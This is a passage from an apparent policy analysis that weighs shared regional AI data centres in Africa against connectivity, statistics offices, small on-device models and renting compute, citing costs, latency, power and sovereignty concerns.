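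If ten countries each built a 2 MW data centre at the $22 million per MW that Raxio's small sites cost, they would spend $440 million. One shared 20 MW site at the standard $11.3 million per MW would cost about half as much, $226 million, before any AI chips. The shared site might also fill faster, because governments and banks in all ten countries could become customers.

Agreeing on where to build it is harder. The host gets the construction work, the tax revenue and physical control of the building, so each government has a reason to want it in its own country. Geography also limits the choice. *Insight Into Africa's Country-level Latencies* found three groups of countries with relatively fast links among themselves: East and Southern Africa, North Africa, and West and Central Africa. Phokeer's older measurements, in *Dissecting the African Internet*, showed delays between groups that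 mostly exceeded 200 ms. Connections have improved since then, but three or more regional sites would be better than a single site for the whole continent, which would still serve many users worse than data centres in Europe do.

Power supply is another consideration, and it favours Kenya. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* found that Kenya's grid emits 95.4 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the lowest of any country it studied. But Kenya struggles to meet evening demand for electricity.

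Laws that require data to stay in its home country would stop customers in other countries from using a shared data centre. Common rules could help, but only 19 African countries have ratified the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection, Aimuengheuwa reports. Those 19 could start without the rest, though they would still have to agree on details such as who investigates a data leak.

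Trust may be the hardest problem. A host government could search the servers, cut their power or shut down the internet during an election. Members could ask for the same legal protection as a data embassy and keep encrypted copies in a second country, but the copies would reduce the savings. They could also start with data that isn't sensitive, such as satellite images, crop statistics and recordings of African languages. Researchers need AI chips to work with such data, and a dispute with the host would do less damage than if the servers held sensitive data.

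Some shared computing already exists on a small scale. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* reports that the UN Development Programme's timbuktoo initiative has launched "AI Compute Nodes" in Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa. These are not data centres owned jointly by several governments, and the ministers' paragraph on shared data centres names no such site. Commercial sites in South Africa already serve customers in neighbouring countries, so a regional market can develop without a treaty. However, those customers have no say in how the sites are run.

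### Connections and skills first?

ECA's own chief economist, Morsy, made one of the best arguments for waiting, telling the ministers that the main obstacle to growth was the ability to absorb, adapt and spread technology rather than access to it. Besides data centres, the conference recommended investing in national statistics offices and local connections, especially in rural areas.

Internet connections would reach far more people than data centres. About 64 per cent of Africans live within range of mobile internet but don't use it, according to Aimuengheuwa. That is about 960 million people. Angela Wamola of the GSMA, which represents mobile operators, gave a similar figure in Tangier, "nearly one billion". She wanted governments to stop taxing imported phones. Fibre is also cheap by comparison. The World Bank approved $500 million in late 2025 for 90,000 km of it. At that rate, the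 $400 million for one AI data centre could pay for about 72,000 km.

Statistics offices get less attention but also matter for AI, because a model can't help plan clinics if nobody has counted the patients. Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, told the round table that a country that doesn't fund its statistics office is "already outsourcing" its data capability, according to ECA's conference bulletin.

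Small AI models need little computing power. A model's memory needs depend mainly on its number of parameters, the values set during training. A model with 3 billion parameters at half a byte each takes up 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on many phones. It contains less knowledge and is worse at reasoning than the largest models, but it can work without a connection. The World Bank's *Data and AI* describes farmers who diagnose crop pests with basic smartphones, and health workers who screen patients without continuous broadband. African Business' *Strengthening Africa’s AI Foundations* (2025) makes a similar case for small, local AI. Small models also give a ministry some of the control ECA wants, since a foreign company can't easily switch off a model that runs on the ministry's own computer.

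Small AI still depends on affordable devices. Wamola warned in Tangier that manufacturers were shifting production towards AI servers, which raises the price of cheap phones, and Africa buys more than half of the world's low-end devices.

A country can adopt AI quickly without owning the computers behind it. An American company controls ChatGPT, yet middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, accounted for more than 40 per cent of its traffic in mid-2025, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). In low-income countries, use remains very limited, the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report* (2025) found.

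Supporters of building now reply that waiting deepens dependence. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) warns that reliance on American and Chinese companies can undermine African sovereignty, and calls their expansion "something of a digital land grab". The longer a government rents from one company, the more its software and staff training depend on that company's tools and the more it costs to switch. Engineers also learn to run data centres on the job. Some African countries face sanctions that already limit their access to digital tools, so they may not be able to rent from American companies at all.

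These arguments support learning to run some local capacity, but they don't show that each country needs an expensive AI data centre. A country under sanctions would have trouble buying Nvidia's chips too, and a government that lets Huawei or Microsoft run its new site may find it just as hard to leave. Richardson and colleagues suggest that countries in this position could put their money into AI applications and training instead, or work with foreign companies to influence the rules.

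A government that rents can also make it easier to switch suppliers. It can use open-source software where possible, keep its own copies of important data, and insist on a contract that lets it move everything to another supplier at a known price. It should test this by moving one service, because the right to switch is of little use if nobody in the ministry knows how to do it.
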